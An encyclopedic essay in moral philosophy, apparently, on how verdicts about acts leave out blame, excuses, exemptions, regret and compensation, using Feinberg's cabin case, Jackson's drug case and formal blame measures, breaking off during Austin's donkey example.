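# Blame, remorse, moral residue and compensation: what verdicts on acts leave out

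## What a verdict on an act says and what it leaves open

In ethics, a verdict on an act is a judgment that the act is permissible, impermissible or required, all things considered. It usually leaves other questions open. The person who acted may deserve blame or have an excuse. Regret or guilt may be fitting, and she may owe somebody money or an apology. A driver who swerves across a lawn to miss a child has done the right thing, but the owner of the lawn can still reasonably expect to hear from her. Philosophers discuss these questions in separate literatures, including those on moral responsibility, moral luck and rights.

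### Permissible, impermissible, required

The words in which people state verdicts are interdefinable. Start with "required". An act is impermissible when there is a requirement not to do it, and permissible when there is no requirement not to do it. If O(p) stands for "it is required that p", then:

- p is impermissible = O(not-p)
- p is permissible = not-O(not-p)

One can also start from "permissible" and call an act required when omitting it is not permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the example of a friend's car due back by noon, where saying that returning it is required is the same as saying that keeping it is impermissible. Acts that are neither required nor impermissible are optional. Every act is therefore exactly one of required, optional or impermissible, and "permissible" covers the first two.

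The word "exactly" depends on a substantive assumption. If an act were both required and impermissible, then by the definitions, doing it and not doing it would both be required. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows, the claim that the three classes never overlap is logically equivalent to the claim that obligations never conflict. On the face of it, obligations do conflict, since people make promises they later find they can keep only by neglecting something else that matters.

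The usual answer separates two kinds of duty. A pro tanto duty has real weight but can be outweighed by another duty, while an all-things-considered duty is what remains after the weighing. The idea comes from W. D. Ross, who called pro tanto duties "prima facie". In *What Makes Right Actions Right*, Ross describes a person who breaks a promise to relieve someone's distress and thinks this right because helping is, in the circumstances, "more of a duty". The duty to keep the promise still has weight. Rights can have weight in the same way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, one innocent person's right to life outweighs the good of saving two strangers, but presumably not the good of saving a billion.

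Zimmerman (2007), in *On the Fulfillment of Moral Obligation*, restates Ross's idea in terms of how well an act suits the agent's situation. Suppose you have insulted Bert. An apology in person suits that aspect of your situation very well, a message on his answering machine suits it less well, and a new car would be overdoing it. Suppose you have also made a promise to someone else, and you cannot both apologise and keep it. Each act then suits one aspect of the situation best and another aspect badly, so each is pro tanto required and pro tanto wrong at once. Overall, an act is required only if it suits the whole situation better than every alternative. Two rival acts cannot each be better than the other, so all-things-considered requirements cannot conflict on this account. If the two acts tie, both are permissible and neither is required. (Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas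 reject this result.)

A verdict, then, reports the outcome of a weighing. It carries no information about what was on the losing side, or whether anything was.

### Judging by the facts or by the evidence

"Wrong" is ambiguous in a second way. An act can be objectively wrong, meaning wrong judged by the facts, or wrong in the evidence-relative sense, meaning wrong judged by the evidence the agent had. Ross's early view, as Zimmerman reconstructs it, uses the objective sense. If someone borrows a book and promises to return it by Friday, she does her duty on this view if and only if the book arrives. Ross accepted the consequence, which he called "curious", that she has done her duty if she packs the book carelessly and it turns up, but not if she packs it with every care and the post loses it.

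*Not Knowing Everything That Matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports Derek Parfit's definitions of fact-relative and evidence-relative wrongness. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense for someone who believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and whose beliefs were true. Parfit also had a belief-relative sense, which depends on what the agent actually believed, sensibly or not. Ross, in his later work, went further and tied duty to the agent's own opinion of what suits her situation. Zimmerman objects that this would make any act right, however vile, as long as the agent thought it the most suitable one.

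The serious dispute is over whether an act's rightness depends on the facts or on the agent's evidence. A driver pulls out of a side road onto a main road without slowing down, and the main road happens to be empty. G. E. Moore, who judged acts by their actual outcomes, would say that she may well be to blame but that it doesn't follow that she did wrong. This is a good reply because nearly everyone already accepts the distinction between being to blame and doing wrong.

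Zimmerman adapts a case of Frank Jackson's that challenges the objective reading. A doctor driving to a patient who needs her comes to a fork with three routes. Route A takes 30 minutes. One of routes B and C takes 25 minutes and the other takes two hours, but she cannot tell which is which. B is in fact the fast one, so on the objective reading she ought to take it. But at even odds, guessing between B and C takes over 72 minutes on average, so a sensible doctor takes A unless saving five minutes is critical. She also knows that A is not the fastest route. On the objective reading, then, the conscientious doctor knowingly does wrong, and Moore's distinction between blame and wrongness does not explain why she ought to choose A.

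Zimmerman concludes that what a person ought to do depends on her evidence, and that only this one sense of "ought" is worth having. If we tell the doctor that she objectively ought to take one road and subjectively ought to take another, she still doesn't know which to take. Parfit thought that we need all the senses and will misunderstand each other without them. Jackson's case seems decisive about what the doctor should do. But Zimmerman's objection to multiple senses is weaker once the drive is over, because someone looking back loses nothing by recording both that B was the better road and that A was the reasonable one.

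### Judgments about acts, character and responsibility

Zimmerman (2006), in *Moral Luck*, sorts moral judgments into three classes. Deontic judgments, which include verdicts on acts, concern obligation. Aretaic judgments concern virtue and vice, such as "he is cruel" or "she is generous". Hypological judgments concern moral responsibility, including praise and blame; Zimmerman coined the word from a Greek term for someone "held accountable or liable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Luck* also lists axiological judgments, which rate states of affairs as good or bad.

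A judgment's type depends on what it evaluates, which may differ from its topic. Zimmerman points out that a person might have an obligation to become more patient. That judgment mentions character, but it is still deontic because it concerns how she ought to behave.

Philosophers disagree about how far deontic verdicts, such as that an act was wrong, can diverge from hypological ones, such as that the agent is blameworthy. *The Prescriptive and the Hypological* (Lasonen-Aarnio 2024) reports that most theorists accept that a person can do wrong and be blameless, but that blame for an act that was not wrong is much more controversial. Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it is possible. Mason (2023) ties the two kinds of verdict closely together, analysing wrong acts as those for which an agent would be blameworthy if she had no moral excuse. Even on this analysis, someone who hears only that an act was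 wrong still has to ask whether the agent had an excuse.

Not everything in the opening list fits Zimmerman's scheme neatly. The claim that the driver ought to pay for the lawn is itself deontic, but it is a verdict on a different act, which she has yet to perform.

### When a distinction is invisible

Let V(c) be the verdict on case c, and let D(c) be something else we want to know about it, such as how much blame the agent deserves. D is invisible in V if two cases c and c′ have the same verdict but differ in D, that is, if V(c) = V(c′) and D(c) ≠ D(c′). One such pair is enough to prove that no rule gives D from V alone.

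Counting values is sometimes enough to show that a verdict doesn't determine D. If the only verdicts are "wrong" and "not wrong", and D takes three or more values across the cases, then at least two cases with different values of D must share a verdict. Blame comes in degrees and debts come in amounts, so a two-valued verdict is unlikely to determine either.

The definition matters for machines as well as people. A value model is a trained system that takes a description of an act or situation and returns a moral verdict or score. An act label is the verdict attached to a described act in a dataset, usually one of two values such as "wrong" and "not wrong".

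### Six people and a cabin window

The standard example of a permissible act that leaves a moral residue comes from Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. You are backpacking in high mountains when an unexpected blizzard puts your life in danger. You find an unoccupied cabin, locked and boarded up for the winter. You smash a window, shelter inside for three days, eat the owner's food and burn his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg holds that you are justified in all of this but have still acted against the owner's rights. He thinks that gratitude and regret would be appropriate afterwards, and that almost everyone would agree that you owe the owner compensation.

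A smaller version, in which the only damage is one broken window, allows a comparison of six people.

- **The guest.** The owner has lost the key and has told her to break a pane and let herself in.
- **The hiker.** The blizzard has caught her in the open, and she knows that she will die without shelter.
- **The thief.** He breaks in to steal, under a clear sky and with no storm in the forecast. Within the hour the same blizzard arrives, and it would have killed him outside.
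- **The vandal.** On a fine day he puts a stone through the window for fun.
- **The tenant.** She has rented an identical cabin on the next plot. The letting agent sent her the wrong directions, her key will not turn, and the agent tells her by phone to break a pane at the agent's expense.
- **The child.** A four-year-old from a picnic nearby throws a stone to hear the glass break.

The verdicts in the table apply only to breaking the window; any theft that follows is a separate act. A justification makes permissible an act that would otherwise have been wrong. An excuse leaves the act wrong but removes or reduces the blame, and an exemption means the agent is not a proper target of blame at all. Agent-regret is the regret a person feels about a harm because she caused it, whether or not she was at fault.

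| Who | Objective verdict | Evidence-relative verdict | Blame | Excuse or exemption | Fitting feeling | What the person owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | Permissible | Permissible | None | None needed | None in particular | Nothing |
| Hiker | Permissible | Permissible | None | None needed (she has a justification) | Regret for the damage, gratitude | Payment (disputed) |
| Thief | Permissible | Impermissible | Disputed | None | Guilt (disputed) | Payment and apology (both disputed) |
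| Vandal | Impermissible | Impermissible | Full | None | Guilt, remorse | Payment and apology |
| Tenant | Impermissible | Permissible | None | Excuse: reasonable mistake (needed only on the objective reading) | Agent-regret | An explanation; payment (disputed) |
| Child | Impermissible (disputed) | Impermissible (disputed) | None | Exemption: early childhood | Disputed | Nothing; whether the parents must pay is disputed |

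The thief's case is like that of Moore's driver, except that the thief also breaks a window. Judged by the facts, his break-in saved his life, just as the hiker's saved hers. His motive was bad, but Ross held that duty never extends to motives, and anyone who agrees will give the two break-ins the same objective verdict. Someone who thinks people can be to blame only for wrongs, and who judges wrongness by the facts, must say that the thief is not to blame for breaking the window and condemn him instead for what he was trying to do. Lasonen-Aarnio rejects the principle that people can be to blame only for wrongs. Jantsch's reply, *The Prescriptive and the Hypological* (2026), which takes its main title from her paper, accepts her account of blame but disagrees with her about praise. On the evidence-relative reading, the thief did wrong, so the puzzle does not arise.

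The two readings' verdicts are reversed in the tenant's case. In *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, Spafford (2025) describes a closely parallel case in which a computer glitch sends a person an email that appears to give permission for some act. She goes ahead, and the supposed sender suffers a real loss. Spafford judges the act impermissible all things considered, but the agent blameless because she was not careless with her evidence. Zimmerman would have to say that she did nothing wrong.

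Philosophers also disagree about whether the hiker must pay. Some think the owner's right has an exception for emergencies, so she never acted against it. Spafford grants for the sake of argument that she did, but denies that this automatically puts her in debt to the owner.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility requires certain powers and capacities. A four-year-old has few of them, so the child's blame cell is empty. The verdict cells are harder to settle. One can say, roughly as parents do, that the child did something wrong and is too young to blame. But if requirements bind only those who can recognise them, no verdict applies to the child at all.

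The rows contain the pairs that the definition of invisibility requires. On the objective reading, the vandal and the tenant get the same verdict, although he is fully to blame and she is not to blame at all. The evidence-relative reading separates them, but it gives the tenant the same verdict as the guest, who, unlike her, has no damage to regret and no stranger to write to. Recording both verdicts for each person is better than recording only one, because it distinguishes the thief and the tenant, the only two for whom the readings disagree. But the guest and the hiker still match on both verdicts, as do the vandal and the child.

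A critic could object to either of the last two pairs. Even if the hiker owes no money, she differs from the guest because she has reason to regret the damage to a stranger's property. If no verdict applies to the child, one can replace the child with an adult who smashes the pane in a frenzy of grief, minutes after learning of a death. Most people would still call his act wrong on either reading, but they would blame him far less than the vandal.

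## Wrongness and blameworthiness

The vandal and the grieving man differ in how much we blame them, even though the verdict on their acts is the same. To explain how this is possible, we first have to say what blame is, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Blaming someone and judging her blameworthy

The blame that matters in ethics is the kind that people give up when they forgive. People sometimes also say that a hurricane is to blame for wrecking a harbour, but they mean only that it caused the damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sorts accounts of the ethical kind into four groups: cognitive, emotional, conative and functional.

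On a cognitive account, to blame someone is to make a judgment about her. Zimmerman (1988) compares this judgment to finding a debit in a person's moral ledger. But one can make the judgment without blaming anybody. A bank robber may recognise that his partner has done something terrible and admire him for doing it so well. Emotional accounts require a feeling that the robber lacks. R. Jay Wallace holds that to blame someone is to feel resentment or indignation at what she did, or guilt if the culprit is oneself. George Sher objects that one can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything towards him. A defender of Wallace can answer that such a person merely judges Nero blameworthy.

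Sher's own account is conative, meaning that it gives desires or intentions a central place. He thinks blame combines a belief that someone acted badly with a desire, rooted in a commitment to morality, that she had not. Angela Smith replies that the mother of a criminal may have both the belief and the desire and still not blame her son. Functional accounts, such as Smith's, identify blame by what it does. She thinks a change of attitude towards a wrongdoer is blame if it serves as a protest against what he did. But people often blame in silence, which is not how they usually protest.

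Brink and Nelkin, in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, try to keep what is right in the other accounts. They think the core of blame is an aversive attitude towards someone, based on the belief that she is blameworthy. This attitude normally leads to anger, rebukes and demands for an apology, but fear or prudence can prevent them. This seems the best account, since it explains why the others fit so many cases. But blame may not require the belief. Portmore (2019), in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame*, points out that a person can blame someone she believes to be blameless, much as she can fear flying while believing it to be safe.

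Blaming a person differs from judging her blameworthy. Brink and Nelkin note that it is coherent to say, "I judge him to be blameworthy, but I do not blame him". There can be good reasons not to blame a blameworthy person. She may already be reproaching herself, the matter may be none of your business, or you may have recently done the same thing. None of these facts makes her less blameworthy. She is blameworthy if blame would be a fitting response to her for what she did, just as a bear is fearsome if fear is a fitting response to it, even when showing fear would be unwise.

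### Wrong but blameless

The tenant whom the letting agent misdirected did something impermissible, judged by the facts, but she is not to blame. Mason (2023) gives a simpler example in *Morality and Blame*. Adam accidentally breaks his friend's precious vase, though he was not careless. Mason thinks Adam's act is wrong, because the fact that it was an accident excuses him without justifying what he did.

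Someone who judges wrongness by the agent's evidence will deny that the tenant did wrong. Johansson Werkmäster (2023), in *Aspects of Blame*, accepts a consequence of this kind for her own view, on which people are blameworthy only if they were aware of the facts that made the act wrong. If wrongness also depends on awareness of those facts, then ignorance of them seems to remove the wrongness along with the blame, leaving no wrong to excuse.

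Blameless wrongdoing is still possible on the evidence-relative reading. Suppose someone slips a drug into a pharmacist's tea, and before she notices anything odd, she misreads the clear label in front of her and hands a customer the wrong pills. Judged by that evidence, she did wrong, but nobody could fairly blame her. Someone could object that a drugged pharmacist doesn't really "have" the evidence on the label. But if every excuse reduces what counts as the agent's evidence in this way, wrongness and blameworthiness coincide only because the objector has redefined "wrong" to mean "blameworthy".

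### Blameworthy without objective wrongdoing

The argument in the other direction is more controversial. Mason discusses a case of Judith Jarvis Thomson's in which Alfred wants to hasten his dying wife's death. He gives her a substance that he reasonably believes to be poison, and he believes that giving it to her is wrong. It is in fact the only cure for her illness. One can set out the argument like this:

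1. Whether an act is objectively wrong depends on the facts about the agent's options, and not on her beliefs or motives.
2. The facts were that the substance would save Alfred's wife and that nothing else would, so giving it to her was not objectively wrong.
3. Alfred gave it to her freely and without any excuse, reasonably believing that he was doing her a terrible wrong.
4. Anyone who does something freely and without excuse, reasonably believing it to be a terrible wrong, is blameworthy for doing it.
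5. So Alfred is blameworthy for an act that was not objectively wrong.

Replace the bottle with a window and the argument covers the thief at the cabin.

Premise 1 only defines "objectively wrong", and premises 2 and 3 describe the case, so premise 4 is the one that needs defending. A parallel case supports it. Suppose a second husband, Albert, has the same evidence, the same plan and an identical bottle that really does hold poison. Until the two women drink, the men differ in nothing that either of them knows about or controls. Some people would blame Albert more because his wife dies (this is the problem of moral luck), but it is hard to believe that Albert is a murderer and Alfred is blameless. Zimmerman, whom Johansson Werkmäster quotes, concludes more generally that blame depends on the agent's state of mind, so a person can be blameworthy for doing what is right.

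The usual reply is that Alfred is blameworthy for something, but not for giving his wife the substance. He might be blameworthy for trying to kill her, for wanting her dead, or for the bad practical reasoning that led him to act. Mason's discussion of apologies gives this reply some support. Mason says that a good apology shows that the wrongdoer understands what was wrong with what she did. Mason applies this idea to people with bad motives, but it also fits Alfred well. He should be sorry that he tried to murder his wife, and it would be bizarre for him to tell her that he is sorry he gave her the medicine.

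Johansson Werkmäster raises a difficulty here, using a case from Peter Graham. James can turn a runaway trolley away from five trapped workers and onto his uncle Chris. He correctly believes that turning it is permissible, but he does so only because he wants to kill Chris and will profit from the death. "Turning the trolley" and "trying to kill Chris" seem to describe a single action, and it would be odd if that action were permissible under one description and wrong under the other. It is also unclear what "trying" refers to. If it refers to a mental act, such as forming an intention, then the trying is separate from the turning and can be wrong even though the turning is not. But James would then be blamed for something an onlooker could not have seen him do.

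The reply probably protects the principle that people can be blameworthy only for wrongs, but it doesn't let us infer from the verdict on an act whether the agent is blameworthy. Someone who learns only that it was permissible for Alfred to give his wife the substance still can't conclude that he is blameless, because he is to blame for something other than giving it to her.

### Jackson's three drugs

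Zimmerman's case of the doctor at the fork in the road derives from one that Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a doctor, can treat her patient John with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve his illness without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

Suppose that drug B is the cure. On the objective reading, Jill ought to give John drug B, so she does wrong if she gives him drug A, although nobody would blame her. If she gives him drug B on a hunch, she does the right thing, even though she deserves to lose her licence for it. The objective verdict therefore doesn't match her blameworthiness, whichever of the two drugs she gives.

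The evidence-relative reading removes both mismatches. If, for illustration, a cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death −1,000, then drug A is worth 90, while a guess between B and C is worth half of 100 plus half of −1,000, which is −450. Given her evidence, Jill must give drug A, and giving drug B is wrong. Alfred and the thief also do wrong on this reading, because what they had reason to believe counted heavily against what they did. One might hope that wrongness and blameworthiness differ only because the facts differ from the evidence.

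That hope fails for several reasons. One is that an agent can believe something her evidence doesn't support. In an example from John Skorupski, a doctor's evidence indicates that a drug will cure her patient, but she believes it will kill him, and she gives it to him. Judged by the facts and by her evidence, she did what she ought to have done, yet she believed she was poisoning him. One could switch again, to wrongness relative to belief, but that brings back Zimmerman's objection about sincerely held vile opinions.

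Verdicts on acts also leave out motive. James, at the trolley, knows everything that matters, so on both the facts and his evidence, he may turn it. Both verdicts would be the same for someone who turned it in tears to save the five.

Johansson Werkmäster imagines a case of moral ignorance in which Andy bullies Dwight, knowing how much it will make Dwight suffer but not believing that it is wrong. On one view, people are blameworthy only for what they consciously believe to be wrong, so Andy isn't blameworthy unless his ignorance stems from some earlier wrong that he committed knowingly. Johansson Werkmäster thinks Andy is blameworthy, because he could and should have worked out that bullying is wrong. Gunnar Björnsson, by contrast, would ask whether Andy's failure came from caring too little about what matters morally. They can all agree that the bullying was wrong on the evidence Andy had.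 They disagree about what would make him blameworthy for it, which that verdict leaves out.

The evidence-relative standard is also hard to apply. Feldman argues that utilitarians who worry that their theory is impractical gain nothing by switching from actual to expected utility. If he is right, an agent can do her best with her evidence, reach the wrong answer and still be blameless. Changing the standard also doesn't account for degrees of blame, since the verdict still has only a few possible values.

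### Permissibility and the agent's reasons

T. M. Scanlon has a general explanation of cases like James's. He argued in 2008 that a person's reasons for acting rarely affect whether her act is permissible, but matter a great deal to blame. On his account, someone is blameworthy for an act if it shows something about her attitudes to others that impairs the relations they can have with her. To blame her is to revise one's own attitudes and intentions in response. If you learn that a friend told a cruel joke about you at a party, you may stop confiding in him and stop looking forward to his company. Scanlon calls this significance of an act for other people its "meaning". James's act was permissible, but its meaning was appalling, at least for Chris.

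The claim about permissibility conflicts with the Doctrine of Double Effect. On one version of the doctrine, causing a death can be permissible if it is an unavoidable and proportionate side effect of pursuing a good end, but intending the death is not permissible. James intends the death. If the doctrine is true and applies to him, he acts wrongly as well as being blameworthy.

Before James acted, a bystander who could read his mind would still have wanted him to turn the trolley, because the five workers' claim to be saved doesn't weaken when their rescuer turns out to be a villain. This supports Scanlon, although it doesn't refute the view that James was permitted to turn the trolley only for a better reason. Scanlon's word "rarely" also allows for exceptions. Promising something you don't intend to do is wrong, in large part because you lack the intention.

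Scanlon's account of blame has been less well received. Wallace objects that it "leaves the blame out of blame", since one can revise a friendship without any of the opprobrium that blame involves. Sher adds that victims of car theft usually have no relationship with the thief to revise. Scanlon answers that all rational agents stand in a moral relationship to one another. But one can reject his account of blame and still hold that motives bear on blame far more often than on permissibility. Mason suggests a way to do this that also preserves the principle that people are blameworthy only for wrongs. Mason accepts that someone like James may deserve Scanlon's kind of blame for the act itself. If James also deserves guilt and other people's indignation, Mason says these can be directed at his motive.

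### Defining wrongness through blame

Despite these cases, a long tradition holds that wrongness and blameworthiness are connected by definition. John Stuart Mill held that we call an act wrong only if we think the agent ought to be punished for it, whether by law, by other people's opinion or by her own conscience. Allan Gibbard replaced punishment with feelings, taking norms of right and wrong to be about when it makes sense for the agent to feel guilt and for others to feel impartial anger. Mason's analysis descends from these views. In full, it is that an act is wrong if and only if it breaches a standard that an agent with no moral excuse would be blameworthy for breaching.

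Mason uses "blameworthy" to mean a fitting target of guilt, resentment and indignation. Whether an act is wrong depends mostly on whether indignation on behalf of others is fitting. If Carl doesn't keep in touch with Bianca, her resentment and his guilt may be fitting, but a stranger's indignation would be out of place, and so would calling his behavior "wrong".

The analysis explains why people who do wrong without an excuse have reason to make amends, since guilt moves people to do so. It also gives a plausible answer about small children. A two-year-old who hits his mother is exempt from blame, so on Mason's view he breaches no moral requirement, and the child at the cabin likewise did no wrong.

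The analysis handles the tenant's case, because she would be blameworthy if she had broken the stranger's window without an excuse. Alfred's case is a problem for anyone who judges wrongness by the facts. He has no excuse and seems blameworthy, so the analysis seems to imply that he did wrong by giving his wife the only cure. Mason repairs the analysis by adding a clause: the agent would be blameworthy if she had no excuse *and knew all the relevant facts*. Had Alfred known that the substance was a cure, he would not have been blameworthy for giving it to his wife, so his act was not wrong. For those who judge wrongness by the evidence, Mason replaces this clause with one about acting from the beliefs that the evidence supports, which handles the case of Skorupski's doctor. These repairs don't seem ad hoc, because each one only specifies which sort of wrongness the analysis is meant to capture.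 But this means we can't use the analysis to decide which sort to care about.

Julia Driver's *suberogatory* acts, which are bad but permissible, test the analysis in a different way. In one example, Roger refuses to give a kidney to his brother Bob, who will die without it. If Roger is blameworthy for refusing even though he has no duty to donate, the analysis is false. Portmore, who also ties blame to wrongdoing, answers that the story leaves out details that matter, such as how close the brothers are and what Bob has done for Roger. He thinks that once we add enough detail to make Roger seem blameworthy, we will also find it intuitive that Roger was obligated to donate. Mason adds that Bob could withdraw his affection and even resent Roger without the case threatening the analysis, as long as impartial indignation would not be fitting. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on our being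 more confident that fitting indignation implies wrongness than we are in any particular counterexample.

Explaining wrongness through blame may also be circular. Brink and Nelkin think that to blame someone is partly to believe that she is responsible for acting wrongly or badly. If they are right, the explanation already relies on the idea of wrongness. Mason tries to avoid this problem by identifying the blaming emotions by their aims. Guilt aims at making amends, and indignation aims at getting the offender to feel guilty and make amends. The success of this analysis probably depends on whether one can fully describe guilt without mentioning the thought "I did wrong".

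Suppose that it stands. Even then, a verdict of "wrong" only yields a conditional about the agent. Write W for "the act was wrong", E for "she had a moral excuse" and B for "she is blameworthy for it". The analysis licenses the step

W → (not-E → B)

and to get from there to B, one needs to know that E is false. The vandal and the tenant both broke a stranger's window, and the conditional in brackets is true of each of them. He had no excuse, so he is blameworthy. She had an excellent one, and the conditional implies nothing further about her.

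Mason's additional clauses make the inference weaker still. With the full-knowledge clause in place, the verdict that Alfred did no wrong implies only that he would not have been blameworthy if he had known what was in the bottle. He didn't know. (The verdict "wrong" does carry one piece of information about the agent on Mason's view, which is that she was not exempt from blame altogether.)

### How wrong and how much blame

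Wrongs can be more or less serious. Torturing someone is worse than lying to them. Mason explains the seriousness of a wrong by how blameworthy a person would be for it without an excuse, citing Thomas Hurka, who also links the two. Other things being equal, a more serious wrong calls for more guilt and more blame.

Johansson Werkmäster compares two liars whose lies do the same amount of harm. One lies to cause needless suffering and the other to impress someone she is in love with. The first is more blameworthy, so blameworthiness doesn't depend only on the harm done. Stress can lower the degree of blame, and in Johansson Werkmäster's view, knowing that the act is wrong raises it. Because such factors often differ between cases, a ranking of acts by seriousness would not be a ranking of how much blame the agents deserve.

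Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, propose a formula for the degree. It measures how blameworthy someone is for an outcome φ of doing an act a, when she could have done a′ instead. They start with the difference her choice made to the chance of φ:

δ = max(0, Pr(φ if she does a) − Pr(φ if she does a′))

They then reduce this if the alternative would have cost her more:

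degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an act, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available act. The bigger N is, the less costs count. Her overall degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest score that any alternative gives.

In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, but the sixth will die with probability 0.2. He leaves it alone. For the five deaths, δ is 1 − 1 = 0, so he is not blameworthy for them. For the sixth death, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if pulling the lever costs no more than leaving it, his degree of blameworthiness is 0.8. If the lever is red-hot and the burn has a cost of 30, his degree of blameworthiness for the sixth death falls to 0.8 × 70/100 = 0.56 with N = 100, and to 0.8 × 10/40 =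 0.2 with N = 40. These two figures differ only because of the choice of N, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept is somewhat subjective.

To apply the formula, one needs:

- a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that give the outcome of each act;
- the acts that were open to the agent;
- a probability for each way the world might be, as things stood before she acted;
- the cost to her of each act, which depends on a utility function and on a decision about which effects count as costs;
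- the value of N;
- the outcome φ for which one is thinking of blaming her.

A verdict on an act does not include the probabilities needed to assess blame, and choosing them is partly a moral question. A man who drinks several beers and drives may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warnings about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would set aside both men's own estimates. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he should have had, and their definition allows whichever distribution seems most appropriate.

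The cabin example shows how much depends on this choice. Let φ be "a window breaks without its owner's permission", let the alternative be leaving the window alone, and set the cost of dying in a blizzard just below N and all other costs at zero.

| Who | Score using the facts | Score using the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Guest | 0 | 0 |
| Hiker | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Thief | Near 0 | 1 |
| Vandal | 1 | 1 |
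| Tenant | 1 | Near 0 |

Scores based on the evidence fit most people's sense of who is to blame. Scores based on the facts count against the tenant but not the thief, so in these cases they match the objective verdict.

The formula has limits even with the right probabilities. It makes no allowance for exemptions, so the four-year-old scores 1 along with the vandal, unless one gives the child different probabilities or costs. It also measures blame only if somebody has already decided that φ is bad. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner observe that if Bob could have shot Tom at no cost and does nothing, his degree of "blameworthiness" for Tom's being alive is 1. In large groups, everybody's score can be very low. If each of many fishermen justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own catch hardly changes the chance that the stocks collapse.

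Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that their formula for blameworthiness also leaves out intention, which they define separately and treat as another ingredient of moral responsibility. Under the formula, someone who turns a trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the death of the one, and so is James, who turned it to kill his uncle.

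## Justifications, excuses and exemptions

Whether a wrongdoer is to blame depends on whether she had an excuse. J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) distinguishes excuses from justifications, starting from what people say when accused. People who justify themselves, he thought, "accept responsibility but deny that it was bad". People who make excuses admit that it was bad but don't accept full responsibility, or any, because, say, they slipped or somebody nudged them.

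The same mishap can be justified or excused. You have a justification if you dropped the tea tray because an emotional storm was about to break out, and an excuse if you dropped it because there was a wasp. Austin also noticed that "blame" covers two complaints. Someone who blames you for breaking a vase may mainly disapprove of the breaking, which you can answer with a justification, or may mainly hold you responsible for it, which you need an excuse to answer. A good reply of either kind clears you to some extent. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, contrasts both with diplomatic immunity, which is a defence but doesn't exculpate anybody.

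Few excuses clear anyone completely. Austin thought that the average excuse leaves us in less trouble, but still in some. For example, if I have broken your dish, my best defence may be that I am clumsy. How good an excuse is also depends on what it is for. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* repeats Austin's example of inadvertence, which is an acceptable excuse for treading on a snail but not on a baby.

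### Excuses and exemptions

In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) approached the subject through the injured person's feelings. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but I won't resent it in the same way. When I accept that he didn't know my hand was there, or that somebody pushed him, I stop resenting the injury. I still regard him as someone I could resent or thank for other things.

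Someone who pleads "He's only a child" or "He's a hopeless schizophrenic" is claiming an exemption rather than a justification or an excuse. If I accept the plea, I see the person himself as someone towards whom resentment is out of place. Strawson grouped these pleas with "He wasn't himself", which people say of someone temporarily affected by, for example, great strain or post-hypnotic suggestion.

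Strawson lists pleas of ignorance and accident, which Austin would call excuses, alongside "It was the only way", which is often a justification. The distinction matters a good deal for deciding whether the act was wrong, but it didn't matter for Strawson's purposes, because he was asking what makes resentment inappropriate, and justifications do that as well as excuses.

R. Jay Wallace's 1994 account explicitly relates excuses and exemptions to wrongness. According to Wallace, people are exempt if they lack the general power to grasp moral reasons and to control their behaviour accordingly. People with an excuse have this power, but Wallace thinks they haven't done anything impermissible. He reaches this surprising conclusion because he takes moral obligations to govern choices. If I break your vase by accident, I never chose to break it, so I violated no obligation.

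Sliwa argues in *The Power of Excuses* that Wallace's account turns excuses into justifications. If a villain threatens to kill my child unless I compliment his hideous sweater, I am justified in lying, so I don't need an excuse. But suppose the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, which sends an innocent person to prison for years. The threats are serious, but less serious than the harm to the innocent person. Sliwa thinks the witness acted wrongly but may still have an excuse, which Wallace's account doesn't allow. She also doubts that obligations govern choices. If your partner promised only to *choose* to pick up the child from nursery, you would want to know whether he also promised to pick the child up.

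Kelly, in *What Is an Excuse?*, raises a different objection, to Wallace's treatment of exemptions. A person either has or lacks a general power of self-control, but many people who have it do wrong under stress or because of a narrow compulsion, and seem less blameworthy as a result. Wallace could instead ask whether the agent was able to respond to the particular reason on that occasion. But then we could hardly ever tell an incapacity from a capacity that the agent failed to use, and a sceptic could say of any wrongdoer that he was unable to do better.

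Exemptions also raise the question, left open about the four-year-old at the cabin, of whether someone who is exempt from blame can do wrong at all. Kelly reports that Wallace thinks it unfair to demand that people comply with obligations if they lack the general ability to grasp the reasons for them. Kelly herself holds everyone who is even minimally rational to the same moral standards, including people who cannot care about morality, because in her view we owe it to victims. She thinks it would be "morally suspect" to tell someone that, because his attacker couldn't have behaved any better, he has not been wronged. This seems right about a violent adult, but her argument is weaker when a small child breaks a window, since I may owe the owner less reassurance.

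### Mistake, accident, duress and loss of control

Austin distinguishes two ways of shooting a neighbour's donkey. You and I each have a donkey in the same field, and I decide to shoot mine. In one version, I take careful aim, fire, and find that the dead animal is yours. In the other, I aim at my own donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I kill yours. Austin leaves readers to say which was a mistake and which an accident. The natural answer is that the first was a mistake, because I hit the donkey I aimed at but wrongly believed it was mine, and the second was an accident, because I aimed at my own donkey but hit yours.

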